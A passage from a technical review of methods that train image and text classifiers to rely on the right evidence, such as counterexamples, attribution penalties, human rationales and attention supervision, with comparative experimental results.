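Corrections in favour of the corner rule should raise *α*<sub>0</sub> relative to *α*<sub>1</sub>, and they did in an L1 support vector machine, a classifier that favours weights of exactly zero. Without corrections, it tended towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer non-zero weights. Corrections in favour of the corner rule moved it clearly towards that rule, and corrections in favour of the top-row rule made it learn that rule sooner. An L2 support vector machine, which favours many small weights over a few large ones, hardly responded to either kind of correction. It could use both rules at once, and the counterexamples did too little to make it drop one.

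The third test used the newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity. Teso and Kersting planted no cue in these posts and removed the headers and footers, which contain the best-known natural cue. In each post, LIME highlighted as many words as there were relevant words on the simulated user's list. Over the rounds, the highlighted words matched the list steadily better with corrections than without them. Teso and Kersting report the classifier's predictive performance only as a curve in an appendix, without numerical values.

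The list weakens this result because automatic feature selection keeps words that help predict the label, including shortcuts. A prolific poster's name could therefore count as relevant, and the simulated user would never strike it out.

### Six methods on the same task

Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of using corrections. They tested them on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, both with added patches, and on photographs of skin lesions that contain a naturally occurring shortcut. Four methods penalise attribution on the marked area. Three of these compute attribution from input gradients, Grad-CAM and influence functions respectively (the last in the variant with second derivatives, which takes more computation). The fourth, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition, which estimates how much a chosen part of the input contributes to the output. HINT instead rewards attribution on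 the relevant area, and the sixth method adds counterexamples.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns give the results on the clothing images when the marks covered only part of the patch and when they were arbitrary.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Clothing, partial marks | Clothing, arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – | – |
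| Patches, labels only | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | – | – |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 59.7 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 21.0 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 75.1 | 70.5 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 79.3 | 55.1 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 57.1 |

On the clothing images, the gradient penalty undid all of the damage (*R* = 1.0) and counterexamples undid nearly all of it (0.95). The Grad-CAM penalty scored 0.66 and CDEP 0.60. HINT undid none of the damage, although it had done well on the digits. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the patch. But HINT gained 21 points on the same images when the marks were incomplete, so its failure with complete marks may be due as much to the training settings as to the method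 itself.

The column for arbitrary marks is a small random-cue control. If a method works because of the marks' content, arbitrary marks should leave accuracy unchanged at about 58%. The gradient penalty and counterexamples pass this test. With arbitrary marks, CDEP still gained 12 of the 18 points it had gained with correct marks, and on the digits it gained 17.8 points compared with 18.2, so something other than the marks' content was improving the network. With the influence-function penalty, arbitrary marks pushed accuracy down towards chance, which would make the method risky to use with annotators who make mistakes.

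On the clothing images, the Grad-CAM penalty lost about 8 points with partial marks instead of complete ones, and the influence-function penalty lost about 13. Counterexamples, whose copies keep whatever the marks miss, lost 26. Friedrich and colleagues describe partial marks as nearly as good as complete ones except for counterexamples, which is generous given the losses for the two penalties on these images.

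The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the patch, while counterexamples needed considerably more. Friedrich and colleagues also let a network learn the shortcut for 50 passes through the data before switching the corrections on. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence-function penalty, so a developer who discovers a shortcut late may not have to retrain from scratch.

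### Leaves, horses and skin lesions

A planted patch is an unusually convenient shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues found a less convenient one in their own data, 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves. Some plants were healthy, and the rest had a fungus that causes leaf spots. A network using hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths beyond visible light, distinguished healthy from infected plants with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing gives 50%). This accuracy was suspiciously high because about half of the infected samples showed no visible spots.

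Grad-CAM showed that the network used the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf discs, to classify infected samples, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel under healthy and infected discs reflected light differently. A plant physiologist examined the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a penalty for relying on the background. Its heat maps then highlighted the leaf, and in infected samples often the spots. Balanced accuracy dropped to 95%.

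The researchers had no photographs without the shortcut, so they painted over the background of the test images. The size of the gain depended on the colour they used. The corrected network scored 87% against the original's 81% with the average colour of the background, and 82% against 50% with the average colour of the whole image. Neither kind of test image looks like a leaf outside the laboratory.

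On ordinary colour images of the leaves, the same correction never got the network to ignore the background completely, even though Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000. Their explanation is that most of the useful information in the leaf tissue lies outside the visible range. If that is right, the network had little else to base its predictions on when it was penalised for using the gel.

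They also retrained a network that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Its attributions moved off the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The tag still accompanied horses in the test set, so some loss of accuracy would be expected if the network had stopped using it. This test cannot distinguish that from the network simply becoming worse.

The skin lesions raise a similar difficulty. About half of the photographs of harmless lesions show a coloured patch, which a network can take as a sign that there is no cancer. None of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues tried improved accuracy on them. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, looked behind the average by scoring three groups separately:

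| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, with patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |

The gap between harmless lesions with and without a patch narrowed from 41 points to 32, so the network relied on the patch somewhat less. But it also missed many more cancers. All three changes would be expected if the network had become more likely to call any lesion harmless, which is not what the person marking the patches wanted. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches in these photographs, the attributions pointed to dark corners, a possible second shortcut that they had not known about.

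### A better explanation from a model that has not improved

The main objection to the penalty methods is that a model may learn to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. Heo and colleagues show how this can happen with the gradient penalty. A gradient measures the effect of only very small changes to the input, and training computes it only at the training examples, so it doesn't capture the effect of the large changes between them.

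Suppose that a cue *c* is either 0 or 1 in every training image, and that the network's output depends on it as

$$f(c) = 3c^2 - 2c^3, \qquad f'(c) = 6c(1-c)$$

The derivative is zero at *c* = 0 and at *c* = 1, so the penalty is zero on every training image. Yet switching the cue from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. The explanation would not highlight the cue in any image, even though the network would still be using it.

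Heo and colleagues prove a more general version for Gaussian processes, models that let developers specify in advance how smooth the learned function should be. They force the derivative with respect to the irrelevant feature to be exactly zero at every training example. When that feature then changes by *δ*, their lower bound on the change in the output still grows in proportion to *δα*/*β*, where *α*/*β* is small only if the model strongly favours smooth functions. They found the same pattern in a small neural network, where the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant feature at the training points but curved between them. Only strong smoothing straightened it. However, developers cannot smooth the irrelevant features alone, and a very smooth network may be unable to respond enough to the relevant ones.

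Their remedy is to train on altered inputs. With *m* marking the irrelevant parts, the loss for one example becomes

$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\bigl(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\,y\bigr)$$

The second term searches for the change to the marked parts, up to a size *κ* per pixel, that most hurts the current network's prediction, and treats that change as a counterexample. Because it tests large changes directly, it does not depend on smoothness.

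This method works less well when many features are irrelevant, because the search becomes too hard to do well. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has *D* irrelevant features, each of which reveals the answer, and one relevant feature that tracks the answer with precision *K*. Training on random alterations, a version of the search that takes less computation, gives the relevant feature a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*). With *K* = 10, that weight is 0.5 when there are ten irrelevant features and 0.1 when there are ninety.

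In a harder version of the digit test, the cue filled half of the image and swapped sides at random. A network trained on labels alone was right 15% of the time. The gradient penalty raised this to 73%, the search for bad alterations raised it to 68%, and the two together raised it to 97%. Every method received the same masks, so the gradient penalty alone had failed to use some of the information in them. When a correction does not help, the problem may be how the model was updated rather than the person's feedback.

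Friedrich and colleagues also checked each corrected network with explanation methods that its training had not used, scoring how strongly each method highlighted the patch. For the gradient penalty on clothing images, the score fell from 25 to 0 with input gradients, the method used in its training, but only from 58 to 27 with LIME. Accuracy had fully recovered, so the remaining highlights did no visible harm. HINT's score on the same images fell from 35 to 28 with Grad-CAM, but its accuracy stayed at 58%. On the skin lesions, CDEP's Grad-CAM score dropped from 35 to 5, but according to LIME the network relied on the patch slightly more than before.

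Explanations can also mislead before any correction. In an example from the digit task, the Grad-CAM map for the uncorrected network highlighted nothing in the corner with the patch, although the network's poor test accuracy proved that it was using the patch. A person looking at that map would have approved it. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a correction and propose their highlighting score as a second measure. The score is useful for spotting disagreements between explanation methods, but it inherits their faults. A more direct check is to change or remove the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

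### Penalising wrong reasons and teaching right ones

Even a penalty that works perfectly only rules out a wrong reason. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that this gives little advantage over training on labels. They also argue that attributions don't reliably show what a network uses, and that the label loss and the explanation loss can pull the weights in opposite directions until neither improves.

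Their own method teaches the right reason by alternating two steps. The first is ordinary training on labels. The second uses a small region that an annotator has marked as sufficient to justify the label, such as a bird's beak. The network processes both the whole image and a copy with everything outside that region blanked out, and training adjusts an extra layer so that the whole image's features resemble the region's.

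The tests used small datasets: triangles pointing up or down, cartoon foxes and cats that differ in head shape, and photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. Tao and Shokri trained 30 networks in each setting. The gradient penalty rarely did better than labels alone. To check what the networks had learned, they also tested them on new shapes that follow the same rule. When networks trained on 100 triangles were tested on which way a pentagon pointed, accuracy was 67% with labels alone, 61% with the gradient penalty, and 86% with the new method.

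Most of these datasets contained no strong shortcut for the penalty to remove, so they were poorly suited to testing its benefits. They do show that marking irrelevant areas helps little when the problem is a shortage of examples. Tao and Shokri also argue against penalties on the grounds that someone who knows about a shortcut can often delete it from the data and train on what is left. This clearly works for a grey patch in a corner, but it is less practical when the feature matters in some examples and not in others.

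Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, made the opposite recommendation, that marking spurious regions is more valuable than marking valid ones. They trained networks on two versions of Fashion-MNIST with patches, which were in random corners in one version and in a corner set by class in the other. They penalised Grad-CAM attributions that disagreed with the marks. In the random-corner version, the overlap between the explanations and the pictured object, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without feedback, 0.44 with marks on the object and 0.65 with marks on the patch.

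Accuracy, however, fell from 87.7% without feedback to 85.2% with marks on the object and 85.5% with marks on the patch. It fell in the other version too. Hagos and colleagues consider the better explanations worth this slight loss. But the uncorrected network was already about as accurate as the best corrected networks in the other Fashion-MNIST experiments, and its attributions hardly touched the patch, so there was almost nothing to correct. We can therefore use the results to rank the two kinds of mark by their effect on heat maps, but not to tell which would correct a network that actually relied on a shortcut.

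The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the experiments tested different conditions. When a strong cue had badly misled a network, penalising reliance on that cue worked and the reward in HINT was unreliable. Pointing to the right region helped more when data were scarce and no cue dominated. The choice also depends on what the expert knows. Tao and Shokri consider it easier to state the right reason than to list every possible mistake. In the leaf experiment, however, nobody could say how an infected leaf without visible spots should look, but the physiologist could still rule out the gel as a reason.

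### Explanations as extra text

A person can also explain a label in words. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, used an artificial task to study when such explanations help a language model, and they controlled everything an explanation contained. The model retrieves explanations and receives them as extra text with the input, and nobody corrects its attributions.

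Each input is a sequence of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another. The two numbers to compare vary from sequence to sequence. The first number in the sequence is an index that points to two candidate pairs, and the second selects one of them. In one example the index is 962, its explanation lists the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the second number is 1, so the label is 1 if the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The training set had 500 indexes with ten sequences each.

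RoBERTa, the language model they used, stayed below 65% accuracy on the sequences alone. When it could retrieve explanations from other training examples, it exceeded 98%. Ten times as many sequences without explanations brought it only to 87%, so in this task an explanation was worth far more than additional labels. Hase and Bansal then varied the task to find out what the success depended on, and arrived at six conditions:

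1. The explanation helps the model work out something that it cannot easily infer from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links an input to the explanations that concern it. Without the index, accuracy fell to 55%.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.
4. The model can work out how to interpret an explanation.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retrieval system starts to learn.
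6. The retrieval system is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

In one variation, Hase and Bansal recreated the problem of being right for the wrong reasons by arranging the training data so that the irrelevant pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the relevant pair. In the test data, the two pairs agreed half the time. Explanations did not help the model pick the right pair, even when they named only the two numbers that mattered. Accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model gets by answering 1 whenever either pair points to 1. This rule is always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they disagree.

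A person would take the naming of two numbers as an instruction to count them. The model received them as two more numbers at the end of a list, and because both rules fitted the training labels equally well, training did not reward it for treating them as anything else. Counterexamples and gradient penalties avoid this problem because the developer decides what a mark means and builds that meaning into the data or the loss. The planted-cue experiments show that this built-in meaning can break a tie between two rules, where an explanation given only as input did not.

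On three real datasets, one of sentence pairs and two about relations between people or things named in a sentence, retrieved explanations brought no statistically significant gain, and the largest difference was 0.6 percentage points. Hase and Bansal concluded that at least one of the six conditions must have failed, but they could not tell which. They expected larger language models to learn during pretraining how to interpret explanations, so the fourth condition may be a smaller obstacle for current models than it was for RoBERTa.

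### Shortcuts nobody planted in text

A planted cue is known to the experimenters, sits in one place, and is demonstrably used by the network. Shortcuts in real text often have none of these properties. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for such shortcuts without human annotators. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that statistical tests link to a particular label. A language model then edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

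Ravuru and Srivastava used this procedure to select ten patterns in a large dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They tested two older classifiers, BERT, which used nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa, which used six. Contradiction was strongly associated with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, but this association influenced neither classifier. In film reviews sorted by sentiment, none of the patterns they could test qualified as a shortcut. The words in those patterns expressed the sentiment, so they were the right reasons for classifying a review.

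A person who marks suspicious words based only on the data would therefore mark some that the model does not use. Some of the real shortcuts would also be hard to mark because they do not lie in any single word. Three of the ten patterns concern how many words the second sentence shares with the first, and another concerns the second sentence's length. Striking out the shared words would remove much of the evidence along with the shortcut.

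Once the system had verified the patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava used them to retrain the classifiers. BERT's accuracy on a test designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut rose by up to 12.6 points, to 65%. The method used no human annotations, so it is an alternative to human correction as well as a way to test it. However, it finds only patterns that a line of code can express, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style.

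The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats detection as a separate step because many methods for removing a shortcut require someone to know about it first. The planted-cue experiments start after that step. They show that correct marks can make a network stop using a shortcut, sometimes completely and with only a few dozen marked images.

Experiments with simulated users also assume an annotator who never tires or makes mistakes. Teso and Kersting had their program mark every irrelevant part that the explanation highlighted and never mark a relevant one, and they suggest giving counterexamples less weight when real annotators are less dependable. At five seconds an image, a person would need about 83 hours to mark the patch in each of Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training images, while a program does it immediately and without mistakes.

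## Text classifiers trained on words that people marked

Marking the relevant words in one text takes time that an annotator could spend labelling another. A study of stored rationales therefore has to show that the marks improve a classifier more than extra labels would for the same effort, but most studies test only whether the marks improve it at all.

### Film reviews and contrast examples

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train text classifiers on fewer examples by collecting more information about each one. Their annotators labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that justified the label. For each highlighted passage, a program created a contrast example by copying the review and removing that passage. A classifier that relies on the right evidence should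 be less confident in the label when that evidence is removed.

For a linear classifier with weights *w*, this becomes a requirement on a review *x* with label *y* (1 or −1) and its contrast example *v*:

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu$$

The number *μ* sets how much confidence the classifier should lose. Training can violate this requirement for a penalty, as with the other requirements in a support vector machine.

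Suppose a positive review scores 1.2, which is enough to satisfy its label, but a popular actor's name contributes most of that score. Removing the highlighted phrase "brilliant and moving" lowers the score by only 0.1, so if *μ* is 0.5, training has to raise the weights of the words in the phrase. The review's score is then higher than its label requires, so the penalty on large weights can reduce the weight on the actor's name. CAIPI's counterexamples instead alter the irrelevant part and keep the label.

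If the inputs are word counts, *x* − *v* contains only the highlighted words. Those words alone must then support the label by at least *μ*, so a contrast example acts much like an extra, very short review containing only the highlighted passage.

*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) calls the improvements from human rationales in this work substantial. But according to *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, highlighting doubled annotators' time per document. They could therefore label about 2,000 reviews in the time it takes to collect 1,000 with rationales. A classifier trained on those 2,000 labels would be harder to beat than one trained on labels alone for the same 1,000 reviews.

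The survey cites one comparison at equal annotation time, by Wang and colleagues in 2020, in which explanations did better. But those were written explanations, which a parser can turn into rules for labelling further texts. Unlike a highlighted phrase, one written explanation can therefore produce many labels.

### A list of words to ignore

Some of the clearest successes with neural networks came from marking words that a model should not use. Classifiers for abusive comments had learned to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse, because these words often appear in the abusive comments in their training data. In 2019 Frederick Liu and Besim Avci added a term to the loss that pushed the attributions of a list of identity words towards zero. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real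 one.

In 2020 Brendan Kennedy and colleagues did something similar with BERT classifiers for hate speech. Their attribution method estimates a word's effect across many possible contexts, so the penalty applies to the word's own contribution. They also tested the classifiers on news articles, which often mention these groups without abusing them. Both methods reduced the bias with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

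Labeling more comments would have been a poor substitute here. If 60% of the training comments that contain "gay" are abusive, compared with 10% of all comments, collecting twice as many comments from the same source would only estimate the same 60% more precisely. Training the model to give the word no weight of its own also takes little human effort, because a person writes the list of words once and a program applies it to every comment.

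It is harder to improve general accuracy by marking words. With enough labeled reviews, a classifier learns that "brilliant" indicates a good review without anyone marking the word. Even when a mark removes a shortcut, accuracy may not rise on an in-distribution test, where the shortcut still works.

In 2022, Brihi Joshi and colleagues made a broader comparison that fits this account. They built ER-Test, a set of tests for classifiers trained to bring their attributions closer to human rationales. This training had little effect on in-distribution accuracy but sometimes produced large gains out of distribution.

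### Which marks a model can use

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, write that attempts to train on rationales had generally failed to improve accuracy significantly. Studies more often reported better explanations, greater robustness, or an ability to learn from few examples, as in work by Huihan Yao and colleagues (2021).

Carton and colleagues looked for the reason in three tasks. In MultiRC, a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. In FEVER, it judges whether a Wikipedia extract supports a claim, and e-SNLI is a natural language inference dataset with human highlights. They first trained BERT on full texts and tested it on the marked words alone. They then trained a two-part model in which one network learned to select the words people had marked and another answered using only the selected words. Finally, they tried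 several changes to this design. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | BERT, full text | Same BERT, marked words only | Trained to select marked words | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, hiding everything except the marked words made BERT more accurate, so the marks contained useful information. But training a model to reproduce them lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The model has to predict the marks for a new text, and its mistakes can hide words it needs.

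Carton and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter by corrupting the human marks on MultiRC. The marked words alone gave better results than the full text until the researchers had removed about 40% of them. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A model that learns from rationales should therefore select too many words rather than too few, but ordinary training on the marks does not encourage this.

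The best variants tagged the selected words as important but left the rest visible. On MultiRC and FEVER they also selected whole sentences, and on MultiRC and e-SNLI they penalised missed words more heavily than unnecessary ones. The gains were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues found these variants by training 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, so part of the advantage over plain BERT may come from the search. Because the second network could see the full text, higher accuracy does not prove that it relied on the marked words.

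Another problem with e-SNLI was that the pattern of marks could reveal the label, because annotators followed different instructions depending on the label they had chosen. This is probably why accuracy on texts reduced to their marked words rose to nearly 100% when Carton and colleagues included such texts in the training data. The pattern can't help a model classify a new text that nobody has marked.

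### Rationales against more pathology reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, made a comparison that most of this research omits. The task was to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in, using 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. They also had 99,125 rationales, which specialists had marked while checking the output of an automatic coding system. When specialists disagreed with the system's first choice, they entered the right site and highlighted the supporting text, so they were responding to wrong predictions rather than to explanations of them.

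The rationales averaged about 14 words, in reports of nearly 600 words. Metzner and colleagues added each rationale to the training data as a separate short document with the same label as its report. This is close to what a contrast example does in a linear classifier.

They trained two versions of Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts. The stronger version has extra attention layers for words and phrases. All training sets contained the same 87,252 reports, and the control set also had as many new labelled reports as there were rationales. The table shows accuracy and macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights rare and common cancers equally.

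| Added to the 87,252 reports | Basic model, accuracy | Basic model, macro F1 | Stronger model, accuracy | Stronger model, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| 94,176 rationales, least sufficient removed | 89.0% | 0.586 | 90.4% | 0.620 |
| 80,950 rationales, stricter filter | 88.8% | 0.580 | 90.4% | 0.610 |
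| 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Adding more reports worked better than adding rationales on every measure. The advantage was clear for the basic model but narrow for the stronger one, where the confidence intervals overlap. Metzner and colleagues recommend labeling new documents rather than marking words in old ones if the goal is accuracy.

Apart from the information they contained, the extra reports may have had the advantage of resembling the test set more closely than the original training reports did. Metzner and colleagues chose most of the test reports at random from the whole collection, and they chose the extra reports at random too. The original training reports came from cases in which a specialist had overruled the automatic system.

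How they used the rationales may also matter. In preliminary runs, using the rationales to guide attention in the basic model raised macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.573, while adding them as short documents raised it only to 0.562. They chose short documents for the main experiment because combining them with the stronger model gave the best overall result (0.592). Using the rationales as targets for a word-by-word classifier lowered macro F1 to 0.525.

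Another test suggests why the marks added so little. Metzner and colleagues cut the marked passages out of the training reports and trained the basic model on the rest. It reached 88.1% on complete test reports, compared with 88.5% when trained on complete reports. Trained on the marked passages alone, it reached 80.1%. The rest of a report evidently repeats or implies most of what the specialist highlighted, and a model with 87,252 labelled reports can learn from all of that text.

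Metzner and colleagues also tested smaller numbers of rationales, adding 100, 500 or 1,000 for each of ten common cancers. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 score was 0.521 without rationales, 0.522 with 100, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000. These differences look more like variation between training runs than an effect of the marks. Only the rationales were scarce in what they call a low-resource scenario, since the model still had all 87,252 reports. Rationales were originally collected to help when labels are scarce, and these experiments don't show whether they do.

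### The price of a rationale

We can use these results to estimate how cheap a rationale would have to be. Let *g*<sub>r</sub> be the gain from the rationales and *g*<sub>l</sub> the gain from the same number of extra labelled reports, and let *c*<sub>r</sub> and *c*<sub>l</sub> be the time that one of each takes. If gains grow in proportion to the amount of data, rationales are the better buy when

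$$\frac{c_r}{c_l} < \frac{g_r}{g_l}$$

For the basic model, the rationales added 0.3 points of accuracy and the extra reports added 1.8. The ratio is about 0.17, so marking a rationale is worthwhile only if it takes less than a sixth of the time needed to label a new report. For the stronger model, the gains were 0.4 and 0.8 points, a ratio of 0.5. With macro F1, the ratios are 0.09 for the basic model and 0.71 for the stronger one. These ratios probably overstate the value of the rationales. Extra data usually brings diminishing returns, so it would take fewer reports than the ratios imply to match the rationales' gain.

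Metzner and colleagues do not report annotation times. In the film review study, marking a document took about as long as labelling it. If the same were true here, labelling extra reports would give better results than marking on all four measures. However, a cancer specialist who has just read a report and corrected its label may need only a few seconds to highlight the evidence. Marking could then be worthwhile, at least for the stronger model, and it would certainly be worth considering if no more reports were available. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that collecting the label and the rationale together gives the most benefit for the effort.

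### Choosing rationales by sufficiency

If some rationales help and others harm, a filter might keep only the good ones. The usual candidate is sufficiency, which measures how well a model can make its original prediction from the marked words alone. Metzner and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid r)\bigr)$$

where *ŷ* is the model's prediction for the full report *x*, and *r* is the rationale. A score of 1 means that the model is at least as confident with the rationale alone as with the full report.

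Their mild filter removed rationales that scored below 0.2, and their strict filter removed those below 0.817. The mild filter raised the basic model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586 but hardly changed the stronger model's. The strict filter gave worse results than the mild one in both models, and worse results than no filter in the stronger model. Filtering also did not make the results more consistent when there were few rationales.

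Carton and colleagues had already tried a similar idea. During training, their model ignored any rationale from which it could not predict the right label. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC, from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER, and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. They suspect that the model had too few rationales left to learn from. High scores may also go to passages the model already interprets correctly, where it has the least to learn.

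Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficiency predicts which rationales will help. Their version of the score is the probability of the correct label given the full text, minus its probability given only the marked words, so a score near zero should indicate an informative rationale. They found no significant relation between this score and the benefit of training on the rationales, but with only six datasets they could have detected only a very strong one.

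Among individual texts, they found that the models were usually more accurate on the tenth with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest, the opposite of what they had expected. The formula partly explains this. In a task with two labels, the score can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and so predicts correctly. A score below −0.5 likewise guarantees a wrong prediction. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about the rationales, but it shows why the score is a poor measure of their quality. The score depends on how well the model handles the full text as well as on what the annotator marked.

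### Different models, different results

Kamp and colleagues also ran the widest recent test of attention supervision. They trained four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 versions of six datasets, three times each, with and without a loss that pulled the last layer's attention towards the marked words. In some datasets the marks were repurposed labels, such as the names of people in a task where the model decides whether a sentence mentions a person.

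The average score improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as expected by chance. Kamp and colleagues then estimated which improvements were consistent across training runs. These made up 83% of the improvements for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. Overall, about ten of the 56 combinations improved consistently.

In one of the successes, BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics it rose by only 1%. This fits the idea that marks help most where ordinary training leads a model to rely on the wrong features, in this case the vocabulary of particular topics. But on the same unfamiliar topics, the other three models' average scores fell by 3% to 7%. Kamp and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Pedro Ferreira, Ivan Titov and Wilker Aziz in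 which guidance from rationales did not necessarily improve results outside the training domain. The out-of-distribution gains in ER-Test may therefore depend heavily on the model and the task.

The largest gain, 22%, came from ModernBERT on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Training with the marked words raised ModernBERT's F1 score from only 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without them. More careful training without the marked words might have achieved as much.

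Several annotators marked each post in HateXplain, so Kamp and colleagues could compare two ways of combining their marks. Keeping every word that any annotator marked generally worked better than keeping only the words that all of them marked. This matches Carton and colleagues' finding that leaving out a relevant word does more harm than including an irrelevant one.

The instructions annotators get about what to mark may also matter. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, used human marks to supervise attention in a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network. This made the attention weights more plausible on all three datasets. Accuracy held up on hate speech and restaurant reviews but fell on e-SNLI.

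Nguyen and colleagues blame the annotation instructions, which led people not to mark many words that the two sentences share. A model has to match those words to classify "a man plays guitar" as following from "a man plays guitar on stage", so training it on these marks would draw its attention away from the evidence. The explanation is plausible, and Carton and colleagues also lost accuracy when they trained a model to reproduce the e-SNLI marks. But neither group collected new marks under different instructions to test the explanation.

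These are all small models by current standards. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) used rationales with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to detect moral values such as care and fairness in text. Part of their system learned from marked tweets which words to emphasise. Adding this part raised F1 scores by up to 0.07 on seven of nine tests and did not raise them on the other two. The largest gain was on a set of only 132 short scenarios.

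### Whether meaningless marks would do as well

CDEP, one of the methods tested on planted patches, improved networks even when the marks were arbitrary. An extra training signal can have this effect, for example by making it harder for a model to fit accidental patterns in the training data. In visual question answering, experiments with random cues showed that well-known gains came from effects of this kind. A similar control for text would mark the same number of words in each document but choose them at random. Carton and colleagues, Metzner and colleagues, Kamp and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues did not train any model this way.

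Carton and colleagues randomly corrupted human marks, but only when testing a model they had already trained. Their result shows that the marked words are informative, but not whether that information caused the gain from training on them. In the pathology study, Metzner and colleagues used the extra reports to test whether effort put into labels would help more than the same effort put into rationales. They could have tested whether the content of the rationales mattered by adding random passages of about 14 words from the same reports. The outcome is hard to predict because their model did almost as well without the marked passages.

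Fu and Rizoiu compared their full system with one that had no rationale supervision. Supervision had a large effect on explanations. The words the system selected overlapped with those people had marked by 0.62 with supervision and 0.14 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fu and Rizoiu did not test a system trained on random marks, so the small gains in F1 could come partly from the extra components.

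A few studies have replaced people's marks with automatic ones. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* reports that automatic rationales were just as helpful as human ones. Nguyen and colleagues built automatic marks from nouns, verbs and adjectives, and used them to guide attention. On restaurant reviews, this made the attention weights match human marks better than training on the human marks did, although the rule also used statistics about which words people tend to mark. These results suggest that a program can do much of the marking for tasks like sentiment classification, where the important words are easy to recognise. They do not show that any marks would work, because the automatic marks were still meant to pick out relevant words.

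## Visual question answering models trained on regions that people marked

In visual question answering, people mark the image regions they consider relevant, rather than words. Training a model to rely on these regions should make it use the image more and language priors less. Some of the largest published gains from human annotations come from this idea.

### Sharpening a blurred image

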